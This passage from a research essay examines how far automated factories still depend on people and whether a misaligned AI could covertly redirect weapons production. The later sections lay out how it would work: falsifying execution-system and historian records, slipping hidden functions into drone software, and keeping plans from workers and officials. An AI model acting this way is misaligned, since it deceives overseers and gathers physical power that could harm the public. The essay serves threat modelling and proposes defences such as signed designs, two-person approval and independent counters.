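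A fair count of maintenance staff has to include the people who set up the machines before they are left alone. A machine may run unattended all night because someone spent the evening loading it and changing its tools.

### FANUC's robot plant

FANUC's plant in Japan has the strongest claim to running without people. AMT reports that the company has operated it lights-out since 2001, that it builds about 50 robots every 24 hours, and that it can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Machine Design's *Barely There* gives the same numbers and attributes them to "one estimate". Both accounts may rely on the same source, so their agreement adds little evidence. A FANUC manager told Machine Design that robots at the plant also made motors and assembled computer boards, and that the groundwork dated from the 1980s.

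At 50 robots a day, the plant would build 1,500 robots in 30 days. It would have to stock the parts for all of them beforehand and find room for the finished robots. If each robot took 500 steps to build and every failed step needed a person, the plant could run unsupervised for 30 days only if fewer than one step in 750,000 failed. The claim of 30 days without supervision is easier to believe if it covers only the machining of parts, or if short visits by a mechanic don't count as supervision. Without a headcount, we can't tell how many people work there after the 30 days.

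Even if the claim is literally true, an AI that could run a factory for a month without people could keep it running through a strike, but not if everyone who makes steel, bearings and chips were gone.

### Philips' shaver plant

*Skilled work, without the worker* (Markoff, 2012), a New York Times report, describes a Philips electric shaver plant in Drachten, the Netherlands, where 128 robot arms did work that hundreds of people did by hand at a sister factory in China. One arm put three bends in each pair of connector wires and slipped the wires into tiny holes. The arms moved so fast that Philips enclosed them in glass to protect the people supervising them. They ran three shifts a day, all year. Each shift had several dozen workers, about a tenth as many as at the factory in China.

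Philips employed 1,700 people at its Drachten site in 2024, according to DutchNews' *Philips to slash Drachten jobs, shift production to Indonesia* (2024), though popular accounts often put the staff at nine quality inspectors. Many of the 1,700 made other products or worked in research, so far fewer worked on the shaver lines. Philips was planning to cut 400 of the jobs because it was moving production of baby bottles and other goods to Indonesia and to an outside supplier. Even with its experience of robots, the company had evidently not found them the cheapest way to make everything.

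Accounts of Drachten also differ on how flexible the lines are. Omron (2017), which supplied robots to the plant and put their number at 200, lists flexibility among their benefits. Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors*, a case study promoting the equipment, describes a system that handles an enormous variety of razors and could change models every day. But EFFRA's *Consumer goods sector*, from a European manufacturing research association, reports that the order of the steps cannot vary and that the parts can differ only slightly in shape. Both descriptions could be accurate. The lines can switch between similar shavers, but they could not make drone motors without a rebuild.

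Siemens, which sells factory software, describes the same trade-off more generally. It says a lights-out plant is easy to set up for mass production of one standard product on a fixed schedule, but harder for complex products with many variants. The plants that need the fewest people are therefore likely to be the hardest to convert to another product. Anduril's hand assembly at Arsenal-1 is easier to switch to another product but needs more people. An AI could not get both independence from people and the freedom to change products from today's plants.

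### Xiaomi's phone plant

Some reporters made stronger claims about Xiaomi's phone plant in Changping, a district of Beijing, than the company did. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said in a video that the company had automated 100 percent of the "key processes". New Atlas reported this as production lines with no humans. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts automation at 81 percent of the whole line and says people still do jobs such as supervision and maintenance.

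The output figures also vary:

| Claim | Phones per year, running nonstop |
|---|---|
| One phone per second (Xiaomi's marketing) | 31.5 million |
| 10 million a year, or one every three seconds | 10 million |
| One phone every six seconds | 5.3 million |

SlashGear calls the first figure an exaggeration and gives 10 million, which is probably the plant's capacity rather than its production. The six-second figure comes from *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026). Xiaomi made 41.1 million phones in the first quarter of 2024 (TrendForce, 2024). Even at 10 million a year, the plant would make only about 6 percent of the company's phones at that rate.

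The "81 percent automation" figure is hard to convert into a number of workers. If the remaining steps took one minute of labor per phone, making 10 million phones a year would require about 87 full-time workers, plus maintenance staff. At ten minutes per phone, it would require about 870, plus maintenance staff. The plant cost 2.4 billion yuan ($343 million), which is easier to justify for phones that sell in the millions than for combat aircraft that sell in the dozens.

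### What keeps people in the plant?

Soft parts are a common obstacle because they bend and don't lie in exactly the same place each time. Tesla ran into this problem before it retreated from heavy automation in 2018. Elon Musk told investors that May that a robot meant to place fiberglass mats on battery packs often failed to pick up a mat or put it in the wrong place, which kept stopping the line. The robots at Drachten handle wires, but those are short and identical. A long cable that has to run through an airframe is much harder to install.

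Cutting tools wear out even when every part is identical. A machining center can carry spares and swap them itself, but someone has to refill the supply. Materials also vary, and a bent connector or a steel bar with the wrong chemistry can cause a fault that nobody programmed the machine to handle. People also have to refit the robots when the product changes. Engineers have little reason to build a robot to clear a jam that happens once a month, since a mechanic can clear it in minutes.

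Shenyang Machine Tool, a Chinese state-owned company, has automated several of the routine tasks in three workshops. Xinhua's *老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践* (2026) reports that carts on rails deliver workpieces to more than ten large machining centers, and the finished parts then move through cleaning, storage and inspection with little human handling. Xinhua calls this a round-the-clock unmanned line, but also describes a night-shift inspector who watches machine temperatures, spindle status, workpiece positions and energy use on screens in a room beside the floor.

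A manager told Xinhua that one person used to look after one or two machines, and that production efficiency had since risen by 50 percent. If one inspector now watches more than ten machines at night, each person on that shift covers at least five times as many as before. The 50 percent must therefore measure something other than machines per person at night. It may be output per machine, or it may include a larger daytime staff.

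Xinhua's *探访“黑灯工厂”* (2026) adds that AI at the same plant raises an alarm when it detects open flames or people smoking, which suggests that people still work there. The article also describes an ore-processing plant where robots inspect and clean the equipment while staff control the whole process from a center two kilometers away. Working remotely is safer for the staff, but the plant still depends on them. 人民網's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), in the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, repeats the Xinhua report, so it does not independently confirm any of this.

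Control rooms are common in heavier industry too. eWeek's *China Bets on AI and Robots to Protect Its Factory Edge* describes operators monitoring production at a "dark factory" that the steelmaker Baosteel runs in Shanghai. SpaceDaily quotes a man named Zhou, who expects factories to "always be hybrid" and says owners want good products and profits more than a dark building. He is probably right about the owners, though "always" may be too strong, because replacing the last few people who keep a plant running saves little money. An AI that could not rely on people would have far more reason than a company to replace them.

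### Are newer robots taking over these tasks?

AI-controlled robots have begun to do some of the remaining work, but most factory robots are still conventional machines that repeat a programmed task. eWeek, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in one year, nearly nine times as many as the United States. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* finds that mature industrial robots have had the biggest economic effects so far, although humanoid prototypes get much of the media attention.

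Xinhua's September report fits that description. It presents the installation of nearly 100 welding robots at a Geely car plant in spring 2026 as a milestone, because they were the first Chinese-made robots to do spot welding in large numbers on a car line. Carmakers automated spot welding decades ago. The report also mentions four-legged robots that work in power facilities and industrial maintenance, but it doesn't give their success rates or how often they need help. If a robot finds a hot bearing on patrol, a person still has to replace the bearing.

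Some humanoid robots have worked in factories. Figure, a California company, reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They had loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, about three for each car, and placed more than 99 percent correctly. Figure sells the robots and measured their performance itself.

At exactly 99 percent, a robot would misplace one part in 100, or about one for every 33 cars. Each set of three parts took 84 seconds, so a person who had to correct every mistake would need to step in about every 47 minutes. That could still be useful to BMW, which has people nearby, but it is far less reliable than FANUC's 30 days would require. Loading similar metal parts into a fixture is also much easier than clearing an unfamiliar jam. These results are a year old, and newer robots may well do better.

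New Atlas also repeats Xiaomi's claim that its plant can diagnose and fix problems without help. That is plausible for software problems, since a system can slow a conveyor, correct a camera or change a machine's settings. It is much less likely that the plant can repair broken hardware, given that Xiaomi still employs people for maintenance.

### The Chengdu fighter plant

Chengdu Aircraft, which makes the J-20, belongs to the state aviation group AVIC. *中國「黑燈工廠」投入殲-20生產 製造效率提升150％*, from the Taiwanese military news channel 自由軍武頻道, summarizes the most specific staffing claims, which the South China Morning Post took from China's official Science and Technology Daily. Automated carts move the materials, machine tools cut the structural parts, and scanners and robots inspect the results and write reports. The company says production efficiency has risen by nearly 150 percent and the need for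 labor has fallen by more than 80 percent.

Song Ge, who runs the company's digital manufacturing center, said that the dozens of machines used to run incompatible software. They now "speak the same language", so staff can operate them remotely and the machines can coordinate. This probably explains much of the labor saving, because people no longer have to carry information from one machine to the next. An intruder might also be able to reach dozens of machines through one network.

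UNIAN's *"Темна фабрика" Китаю удвічі підвищила ефективність виробництва винищувачів J-20*, a Ukrainian summary of the same report, differs from the Taiwanese version on two points. In the Taiwanese version, two or three employees used to take turns monitoring the equipment, and the need for labor fell by 80 percent. UNIAN writes that the plant used to need two or three shifts of workers, and that its working hours fell by 80 percent. Depending on which version is right, the 80 percent could refer to a few people monitoring equipment or to a large workforce.

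"Efficiency" is also ambiguous here. If it refers to output per worker, a 150 percent rise means each part takes 60 percent less labor. If it refers to total output, and the workforce shrank by 80 percent, each part takes 92 percent less labor. Neither figure would be surprising for machining, which is among the easiest kinds of work to automate.

The reported 21 hours a day are running hours, and workers may be present for some of them. That leaves up to three hours a day for work such as maintenance, loading and changing tools. An article on zgm.cn, a Chinese website, calls the plant a smart factory "without workers", where 128 automated carts deliver materials. It also describes the dark factory as brightly lit.

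Machining the parts is only one stage of building a fighter. If it made up a tenth of the total labor (the real share isn't public), cutting machining labor by 80 percent would reduce the total by 8 percent. Many more people work for suppliers, in addition to the workers who assemble the aircraft. According to Zgm.cn, the surrounding district alone has 244 supporting companies that make onboard equipment, composite materials and industrial software.

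### Missiles, shells and drones

Much less has been claimed publicly about automated Chinese production of other weapons. China Daily's *Era of 24/7 unattended output is here* (2021) lists parts for rocket ignition devices among the goods that dark factories make, along with steel plates, phones and household motors. The devices could be for missiles or space rockets, and they are only one component. There seems to be no public staffing figure for a Chinese shell or drone line to compare with Scranton or Alabuga. China may have highly automated lines that it keeps secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence against them.

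Official plans make further automation likely. In January 2026 several Chinese ministries published a plan to speed up the use of AI in manufacturing. Xinhua reports that China has more than 56,000 smart factories rated basic, over 9,000 rated advanced, over 500 rated excellent and 15 rated leading. These ratings don't show that a plant can run without people. Shenyang Machine Tool, for example, is rated excellent and employs a night-shift inspector.

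A Chengdu Aircraft plant is rated at the leading level, according to Huanqiu's *探访中国先进战机的致胜秘诀*, on the Chinese-language site of the Global Times. The Securities Times reports that AVIC has since called for faster construction of intelligent production lines across the group. The rating and AVIC's instruction are good evidence that automation is a priority, but they don't show how many people have left the factory floor.

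### Which claims could an outsider check?

Huanqiu reports that journalists from China's central state media toured the Chengdu dark factory at an AVIC open day on May 7, 2026. The efficiency figures reached the South China Morning Post within a week, so they may well come from that visit. Invited reporters can confirm that the carts and machines exist, but they could not have compared the payroll before and after automation or watched the plant for a month.

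Outsiders have better evidence about the size of China's fighter industry. *China Stealth Fighter Output Hits Breakneck Speeds* (Ishara, 2026) describes satellite images of the Chengdu and Shenyang plants expanding. The Taiwanese report also cites an estimate by RUSI, a British defense institute, that China had about 300 J-20s by mid-2025 and might have 1,000 by 2030. Reaching 1,000 would require roughly 130 to 155 new aircraft a year. China could reach that rate with more workers, more robots or both.

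| Claim | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The fighter plants have grown (Ishara) | Yes, with commercial satellite images |
| China had about 300 J-20s by mid-2025 (RUSI) | Partly, by counting aircraft at bases and in photographs |
| A Chengdu plant has the top smart-factory rating (Huanqiu) | Yes, in the ministry's published list, but the rating does not measure staffing |
| Machines run more than 21 hours a day (自由軍武頻道) | Only with access to the machines' logs |
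| Labor needs fell by more than 80 percent (自由軍武頻道) | Only with staffing records and a clear definition |
| Workers still do the final assembly (自由軍武頻道) | Only with access, but the company had little reason to invent it |
| The Chengdu plant has no workers (zgm.cn) | Only with access, including to maintenance staff and contractors |
| A dark factory makes rocket ignition parts (China Daily) | Only with access to the plant |

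A foreign engineer could settle most of these questions by spending a month inside the Chengdu plant, counting everyone who came in and noting what they did, but China is unlikely to allow that at a factory that makes stealth fighters.

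## Do human workers act as a check on what a factory makes?

Human workers can stop a factory from serving a hidden purpose, but only if some of them know that purpose and have the power to act. Most factory workers have neither the knowledge nor the power. In the 1940s, thousands of women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium for an atomic bomb without knowing it. In 1974, Scottish workers found out whose jet engines they were repairing and refused to work on them for four years.

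*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats the need for human cooperation as a historic limit on seizing power. Anyone who wanted to take over a country needed soldiers and officials to go along, and enough of them might refuse. AI could remove that limit by doing their work. The paper mainly concerns small groups of people who use AI to take power, but the same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI that needs a factory. As long as the factory needs human workers, they might notice something wrong, refuse to do the work, tell an outsider or go on strike.

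A factory worker is in a weaker position, though, than a soldier who can see what he is doing when his commander orders him to fire on a crowd. Someone who solders motor wires can't tell from the wires who will fly the drone. To act as a check, she would have to find out, object, be able to withstand the consequences and reach somebody who could stop the plant.

### The operators at Oak Ridge

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge separated the uranium-235 used in the Hiroshima bomb from the more common uranium-238. Young women, many just out of high school, watched over the separating machines, called calutrons, and adjusted the dials. The plant employed 22,000 people at its peak, according to an engineer's recollection on the Y-12 National Security Complex website. The National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls* counts about 10,000 operators and says the administrators gave them no clue about the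 purpose of the work. The Department of Energy's *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* (2018) says that most of them didn't know the purpose and had heard only that the work was vital to the war effort. One operator, Gladys Owens, came back in 2004 and told Smith, the plant's historian, "I never did know what I was doing".

The operators did not need to know what the machines were for, and in a contest they did the job better than a group of scientists. According to the National Park Service, one reason was that an operator who noticed a problem told her supervisor, while a scientist would try to fix it. Reporting problems this way also helped to keep the secret, because the operators had no reason to work out the machines' purpose.

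The operators also could not learn much from the product, because the plant made so little of it. Its 1,152 calutrons produced 140 pounds of uranium-235 in 1944 and 1945, or about 6 grams per operator. Drones are harder to hide from the people who build them, because finished drones come off the end of the line.

The Army kept the secret mainly through compartmentalization, telling people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. The Nuclear Museum describes a system of colored badges in which construction workers and low-level engineers generally wore red or blue and knew little, while top scientists wore white and generally knew that the goal was a bomb. Shapin writes in *Loose Talk* that the Army also restricted what many elite scientists knew, and that these scientists were harder to manage because they were used to talking openly about their work.

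Plenty of information still got out. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) summarizes the project's official history, which counts over 1,500 leak investigations, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. Neither the leaks nor the spies stopped the project from finishing the bomb. The official history attributes the secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the troops. Fear may have helped too, since some operators remembered that coworkers who asked too many questions disappeared from their jobs.

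Oak Ridge is good evidence that an employer can, for more than a year, keep machine operators from knowing what they are making. But an AI that redirected a plant would have a harder task than the Army did, because it would also have to deceive the managers and security officers, who at Oak Ridge knew the purpose and enforced the rules. People in weapons plants already expect secrecy, which would help the AI. A worker who asked about the customer and got no answer might not be suspicious.

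### The leaks from Alabuga

Alabuga's managers tried to keep their drone plant secret with cover stories. According to Faragasso and Albright, they referred to the Shahed project as motorboat manufacturing. When recruiters mentioned drones at all, they emphasized the M5, a reconnaissance drone that another company, Albatross, made in the same building and advertised for civilian use. Albatross had 2,500 of the building's 40,000 square meters, and the rest was for Shaheds. Applicants who asked what "composite manufacturing" meant got evasive answers about the uses of composites in fields such as mining and medicine. Even some of the recruiters didn't know what the plant made. A deputy headmaster in Uganda told the Wall Street Journal that he had been unaware his recruits would build drones.

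The secret came out in July 2023, when the Russian publication Protokol reported that students were making drones at Alabuga. A month later, the Washington Post and Albright's institute published findings from leaked company documents, including a staffing presentation, a production schedule and a travel list of 52 people, 40 of them students. These look like office papers, so the leak probably came from someone with access to the plans rather than a recruit who glued airframes.

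Many people may have had that kind of access. The early staffing plan put 242 people, about a fifth of the planned daytime workforce, in the design, production, technology and IT departments. Of those 242, 136 were student interns.

The leaks came when the plant had made few drones of its own, and its output kept growing afterwards. Russia's government could have closed the plant, but it wanted the drones. If an AI had been redirecting the plant without the government's knowledge, the same documents would have alerted a government with good reason to step in. Alabuga is therefore better evidence of how likely people are to leak than of whether a leak would stop an AI.

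It also suggests that workers may find out the truth and stay anyway. Once at the plant, they may well recognize an attack drone. But students who quit may face a bill for their tuition, and the foreign women live in company housing far from home.

### The engines at East Kilbride

Workers at a Rolls-Royce plant in East Kilbride, near Glasgow, did stop military work. Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018) describes how Robert Somerville, a union shop steward, brought a motion condemning Chile's September 1973 military coup to a union meeting a few days later, and the members passed it. By then, their plant was the only one in the world that serviced the engines of the Hawker Hunter, the main jet of Chile's air force.

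Four engines arrived at a factory for overhaul in 1974. IAMAW's *Once Upon a Time in Chile (and Scotland)*, an account on a machinists' union website, says an inspector found from the paperwork that they belonged to the Chilean air force. The workers refused to repair them. The refusal lasted until 1978, when the engines disappeared from the factory overnight, according to The Herald.

It is less clear how much the boycott hurt Chile. Jacobin says it grounded most of the air force for years. *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years*, by Bustos Sierra, makes a similar claim in its title. Bustos Sierra also directed a documentary about the workers. Four missing engines could not have grounded that many jets, so both claims presumably include aircraft whose engines Chile could not get serviced elsewhere. Both accounts are also admiring of the workers, so the larger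 claims need some caution.

The East Kilbride workers had a union that had already taken a position on the coup, and Chile had nowhere else to send the engines. Most workers in a weapons plant would lack at least one of these advantages. Even with both, the East Kilbride workers could only refuse to repair the engines. They couldn't stop someone from taking them away. A strike would likewise do little against an AI that already had its drones.

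The inspector's discovery also depended on accurate paperwork, because a Hawker Hunter engine looks much the same whichever air force owns it. If the documents had named a different customer, the workers would probably have repaired the engines. An AI that controlled the plant's records could have changed the customer's name.

Accurate warnings can also fail because nobody acts on them. In January 1988, a letter to the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, warned that lathes from the machine tool company Matrix Churchill would be used to make shell cases. Officials circulated it around the government, according to The Independent, and a later official inquiry called it "highly significant". A whistleblowing charity argued that the government would not have granted further export licenses if it had acted on the warning. Instead, prosecutors put four of the company's directors on trial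 for supplying Iraq. Protect's *1992 Matrix Churchill* says that the trial collapsed when it emerged that the government had advised the company on how to sell arms there. Like Moscow in the Alabuga case, the officials showed little urgency about the warning. If an AI sorted the officials' mail, it could evade this check even more easily by keeping such warnings from reaching them.

### Workers who take instructions from an AI

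An AI could make human workers much more productive while leaving them knowing even less about the work. Forethought calls this AI-directed human labor. Workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, so the AI could watch them and give each one specific advice as they worked. It would also use the data to improve whole factories and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects.

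Forethought estimates that this could increase physical output about tenfold. It multiplies factors of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organizations and 2 for more manual workers, then rounds the product from 12 to 10. It describes the whole analysis as a rough research note.

The factor of 2 for individual workers comes from studies in which the best people in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Forethought takes the top of that range and assumes that good instructions would bring almost everyone up to it. Instructions would help a beginner who doesn't know the next step, but they would help less if the best workers produce more because they are stronger, more careful or more practiced. But Forethought also thinks an AI might push people beyond the best of today's workers, in which case the factor could exceed 2.

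The factor of 3 for organizations reflects the gap between top firms and average ones. Some of that gap probably comes from better machines, products and recruits, which an AI manager could not supply through planning alone. But the Ukrainian drone maker Vyrii tripled or quadrupled output per assembler by dividing up the work. A threefold gain is believable for simple handwork in a badly organized plant, but much less so at Scranton, where a steel billet needs over an hour in the furnace however well the staff are organized.

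The last factor of 2 comes from adding manual workers, not from raising productivity. It assumes that AI takes over office work and that the people who did it move to manual jobs, which doubles the number of manual workers. Output would double only if tools, floor space and materials doubled too. Leaving this factor out makes more sense for a single weapons plant and reduces the estimate to a sixfold gain per worker. With more cautious values of 1.5 for workers and 2 for organizations, the gain would be threefold.

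If a Geran now takes 270 to 530 hours of labor, even a sixfold gain in productivity would leave 45 to 90. Better instructions also can't fix a shortage of carbon fiber or nitrocellulose. The plant would still need people, but the AI could build the same number of drones with fewer of them, and a smaller group would be easier to choose carefully and watch.

This kind of management would also make workers a weaker check on what the factory produces. A person who receives one step at a time through an earpiece does not need to see the drawing, the order or the delivery address. At Oak Ridge, the operators reported problems to human supervisors, some of whom knew more than the operators did. In an AI-directed plant, a worker who noticed something odd would report it to the AI. The camera used to help her fit a part would also record her if she hesitated or discussed her concern with a coworker.

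### A thousand people or tens of millions?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss how many such workers an AI would need to keep a civilization of machines running. Cotra suggests that a thousand people, or perhaps thousands, might be enough. They would do unskilled physical work, wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which the AI directed them, and millions of robots would do everything else. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks it would take tens of millions of people, although he later says he isn't sure of the number.

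Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how much work would still need people. Cotra is thinking of today's most automated factories, where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee points to jobs such as mining, logging and replacing cables on telephone poles. A robot might do 99 percent of such a job, but someone would have to be on site for the last 1 percent, and a worker in Taiwan can't help at a mine in Chile. Lee also argues that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could use ones that broke down every week and keep repairing them.

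Lee's percentages give a figure between the two estimates. If the work took 10 million bodies and people did 1 percent of it, the AI would need 100,000 full-time workers. The real number would be higher because the jobs are scattered, and many workers would spend most of their time waiting for a robot to get stuck. It would reach 10 million if each person were busy only 1 percent of the time.

The size of this group affects whether its members could resist. An AI might be able to select a thousand people for their loyalty or hold them by force, but it could hardly do that with tens of millions of people in every mining region of the world. However, each member of the smaller group would be harder to replace, so a strike by 200 of them might do more damage than a strike by 200 people in the larger group.

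Workers' expertise also gives them power. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, it could take decades to restart the factories from textbooks, because so much of what the staff know about particular machines isn't written down. An AI would struggle to replace these experts if they refused to work. Cotra expects this advantage to shrink. Companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on what the experts know, and a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

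Lee doubts that people would put up with taking orders through an earpiece, or at least hopes they wouldn't. He may be right about a society that an AI openly rules, but workers in an ordinary-looking factory with good wages might comply. The operators at Oak Ridge accepted work that nobody explained to them, and the workers in *AI 2027* follow Agent-5's instructions because the zones pay well. People would have a much stronger reason to refuse if they learned that the AI planned to kill them, so the AI would have to hide the plan from them until it no longer needed them.

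### Which workers matter most?

Workers who see the whole product, the order and the destination are the most useful check on what a factory makes, even though far more workers each fit a single part. The table shows what people in different jobs could notice if an AI redirected a drone plant.

| Job | What the person sees | What the person might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler | One part and its instructions | A strange part, but not a strange customer |
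| Final tester | The finished drone | A visible change, or a hidden function if the test looks for it |
| Parts buyer | Orders and purchases | More motors than the orders require |
| Shipping clerk | The drones and the address | A delivery to an unfamiliar place |
| Contract manager | The order and the customer | An order that the customer did not place |

None of these people sees both what the plant makes and who it is for. A tester could approve a good drone going to the wrong buyer, and a contract manager could check a genuine order while the plant builds 200 extra drones. The inspector at East Kilbride was so useful because he could see both the engines and their paperwork.

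None of the five would notice anything wrong if the AI had instead persuaded officials to order the drones openly.

Software is likely to take over office jobs like parts buyer, shipping clerk and contract manager first. To keep human workers as a check, a company would need to leave some of those jobs to people and let them compare the product with the order and the destination. They would also need a way to confirm the order outside the plant's own software, such as phoning a customer they know personally.

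## Could a factory's software be used to change what it builds unnoticed?

An intruder who took control of a modern plant's production software could probably change what the plant builds. Keeping the change secret for long would be much harder, because other people keep track of the parts, working hours and trucks the plant would use. The main exception is a change to a drone's own software, which would require none of these. American rules for defense contractors give only limited protection, because they are mainly about keeping information confidential.

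### From order to machine

Engineers often describe a plant's software using ISA-95, a set of standards that sorts a manufacturer's activities into five levels. The International Society of Automation (ISA) developed it in the mid-1990s to help business and factory software exchange information. It is still widely used, and ISA (2025) announced a new edition of its first part in April 2025.

Suppose a defense ministry orders 100 FPV drones from a plant that cuts its own frames by machine and assembles the drones by hand, at Vyrii's pace of one every three minutes. The order would pass down through the levels like this:

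| Level | Typical systems | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Business planning | Enterprise planning software | Records the customer, price and delivery address, and orders 400 motors |
| 3. Manufacturing operations | Manufacturing execution system, supervisory control | Splits the order into jobs, books five hours on the assembly line, and sends out the design and work instructions |
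| 2. Control | Controllers, which are small industrial computers that run machines | Turn the cutting job into exact movements |
| 1. Sensing and moving | Sensors, motors and valves | Move the cutter and measure its position |
| 0. Physical process | Machines and materials | The cutter goes through a carbon-fiber sheet |

Supervisory control is the software that lets operators watch and adjust many machines from one screen. Together with the controllers, sensors and networks, it makes up the plant's industrial control system. The human assemblers get their instructions directly from the level 3 software, with no controller in between.

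Production data then passes back up to the planning software. Sensors report each cut, and the controller counts the frames. The execution system links each drone's serial number to its motors, its assembler and its test result. OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary from an industry group that sets standards for exchanging factory data, says level 3 software normally has this information within seconds. Level 4 software gets its figures daily or within a few hours of the end of a shift. By evening, the planning software shows 100 drones finished and 400 motors used, and a shipping clerk books a truck.

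Managers who look at the planning software see only what the execution system reported. If the line built 120 drones and the execution system reported 100, they would need another source to discover the extra 20. The cutting machine's controller would have counted 120 frames, but it has no information about orders, so someone would have to compare its count with the reported 100.

### What each kind of redirection would need

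To get 20 extra drones out of this plant, an AI would have to make the purchasing, stock, job, test and shipping records all show 100 drones. The parts buyer, line supervisor, final tester and shipping clerk would have to overlook the extra drones or believe that someone had ordered them.

The extra drones would also need 80 motors, 20 batteries, another hour of assembly, storage space and a truck, none of which software can supply. The AI would need explosives from a separate source, which would probably have its own records and guards.

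An auditor would learn little from electricity use here, because people do most of the work by hand, but could learn more from it at a shell plant. Heating one of Scranton's 115-pound steel billets to 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit takes roughly 10 kilowatt-hours, even if no heat escapes. At the plant's March 2026 output, making 1,000 extra shell bodies a month would raise the furnace's energy use by about 7 percent. The auditor could compare the energy bill with the reported output, though a furnace running badly might cause a similar rise.

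If the AI altered the drones instead of making more of them, the parts, hours and deliveries could all match the order. An added radio would still show up in the purchasing records, and the assembler would have to fit it. A change to the drone's software would leave no such trace, though the engineer who approves the software, the person who installs it and the final tester would all have to miss it. The best chance of finding the change would be to compare the installed software with the approved version or to test for hidden functions.

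None of these checks would help if the AI persuaded officials to order the drones openly, because the records would be accurate and the government would supply the parts, explosives and trucks.

### Past intrusions

Attackers have secretly manipulated industrial equipment before, and in 2026 AI agents got into real outside systems without authorization, including Hugging Face's. A plant's owners can therefore reasonably assume that an AI might get into their network.

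Neither fact shows that anyone, human or AI, can secretly control a production line for months. Sabotage can succeed by making a machine fail, but redirection requires that the machines keep working, the products pass their tests and someone takes them away, all without the staff suspecting anything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to make, store or move a physical object.

### More control in software, and more records

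In older plants, switching to a new product often meant building new tools and fixtures, so many people knew about the change. A plant with a flexible layout, like Arsenal-1, can make much more of the switch with a new design and new instructions.

Control is concentrated at level 3. The OPC Foundation's list of level 3 functions includes scheduling, work instructions, quality assurance, maintenance, stock movements and product tracking. An intruder who controlled all these systems could decide what happens on the factory floor and edit much of the record of it. When a foreman, a storekeeper and an inspector each kept a paper book, an intruder would have had to falsify all three.

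However, a modern plant also keeps far more records than a basement workshop, which might keep only a delivery note. Many plants have a data historian, a database that stores time-stamped readings from the controllers. If the cutting machine had ten sensors and the historian stored one reading per second from each, a five-hour run would produce 180,000 readings.

Falsifying 180,000 readings to match the job records and test results would be tedious for a person, but a capable AI might do it quickly. The number of records therefore matters less than whether some are stored where the AI can't change them.

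### How a plant could protect its orders

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), which engineers know as NIST SP 800-82, is the main American guidance on securing factory equipment. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. The guide arranges its defenses in five layers: security management, physical security, network security, hardware security and software security. Five measures seem especially useful for production orders.

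A plant can put its machines on a separate network from its office computers, so that someone who breaks into the email system can't send commands to a cutting machine. IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, does this by grouping equipment into zones and restricting the connections between them. Complete separation would defeat much of the purpose of a software-defined plant. Anduril, for example, wants an engineer's design change to reach the technician automatically. As a compromise, a plant can send production records out through a one-way link and let orders in only through a restricted connection that people supervise.

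The plant can also require two people to approve each job, ideally one at the plant and one at the buyer, with separate accounts and devices. A single stolen password would then not be enough to order 20 extra drones. Ukraine's DOT-Chain platform gives up some of this protection for speed. Two approvals add little protection if both people click through hundreds of requests a day, or if both rely on a summary from the same AI.

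Engineers can protect designs by signing the files digitally. A signature is a number computed from the file with a secret key, and any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. Machines and test stations can reject files without a valid signature. This would catch changes an AI made to a drone's software after engineers had approved it, but not a hidden function already in the approved version. Someone independent therefore has to review the design before signing it and keep the key out of the AI's reach. Where people do the assembly, their work instructions need signatures too.

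The buyer could check the number of units by installing its own counter or camera at the exit and keeping it off the plant's networks. If the plant reported 100 drones and the counter showed 120, someone could investigate. A counter that sent its readings through the plant's software would be a much weaker check. Counting can't detect drones that have been altered.

Copies of the production records are most useful if they leave the plant quickly. Since level 3 software has the information within seconds, the plant could send each entry immediately to the buyer or an auditor, who would store it where nobody at the plant could edit it. If an intruder later changed the original, it would no longer match the copy. If the plant sent only daily totals, the intruder would have hours to adjust the figures before they left. Entries that were false from the start would still get through, so the buyer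 should compare the copies with its own counter.

Most of these measures slow production a little. A government that wanted weapons urgently might waive them, as both governments waive other rules for the special economic zones in *AI 2027*.

### What American rules require

American defense contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, must follow a set of requirements called NIST SP 800-171. The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that they do. The requirements include access control, system monitoring and incident response, which would make a break-in harder. But a plant could keep every drawing confidential and still build drones that nobody ordered.

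Assessors also leave much of the factory floor untested. DoD CIO's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024), for the middle of the program's three levels, classes operational technology and test equipment as "specialized assets" that contractors cannot fully secure. A contractor must list this equipment and describe in its security plan how it manages the risk. The assessor reads the plan but does not assess the equipment against the other requirements. A plant could therefore get its certificate without anyone testing the controllers on its cutting machines or the test stands used to pass or fail drones. The full assessment does cover systems that store or process controlled drawings, which probably include many execution systems.

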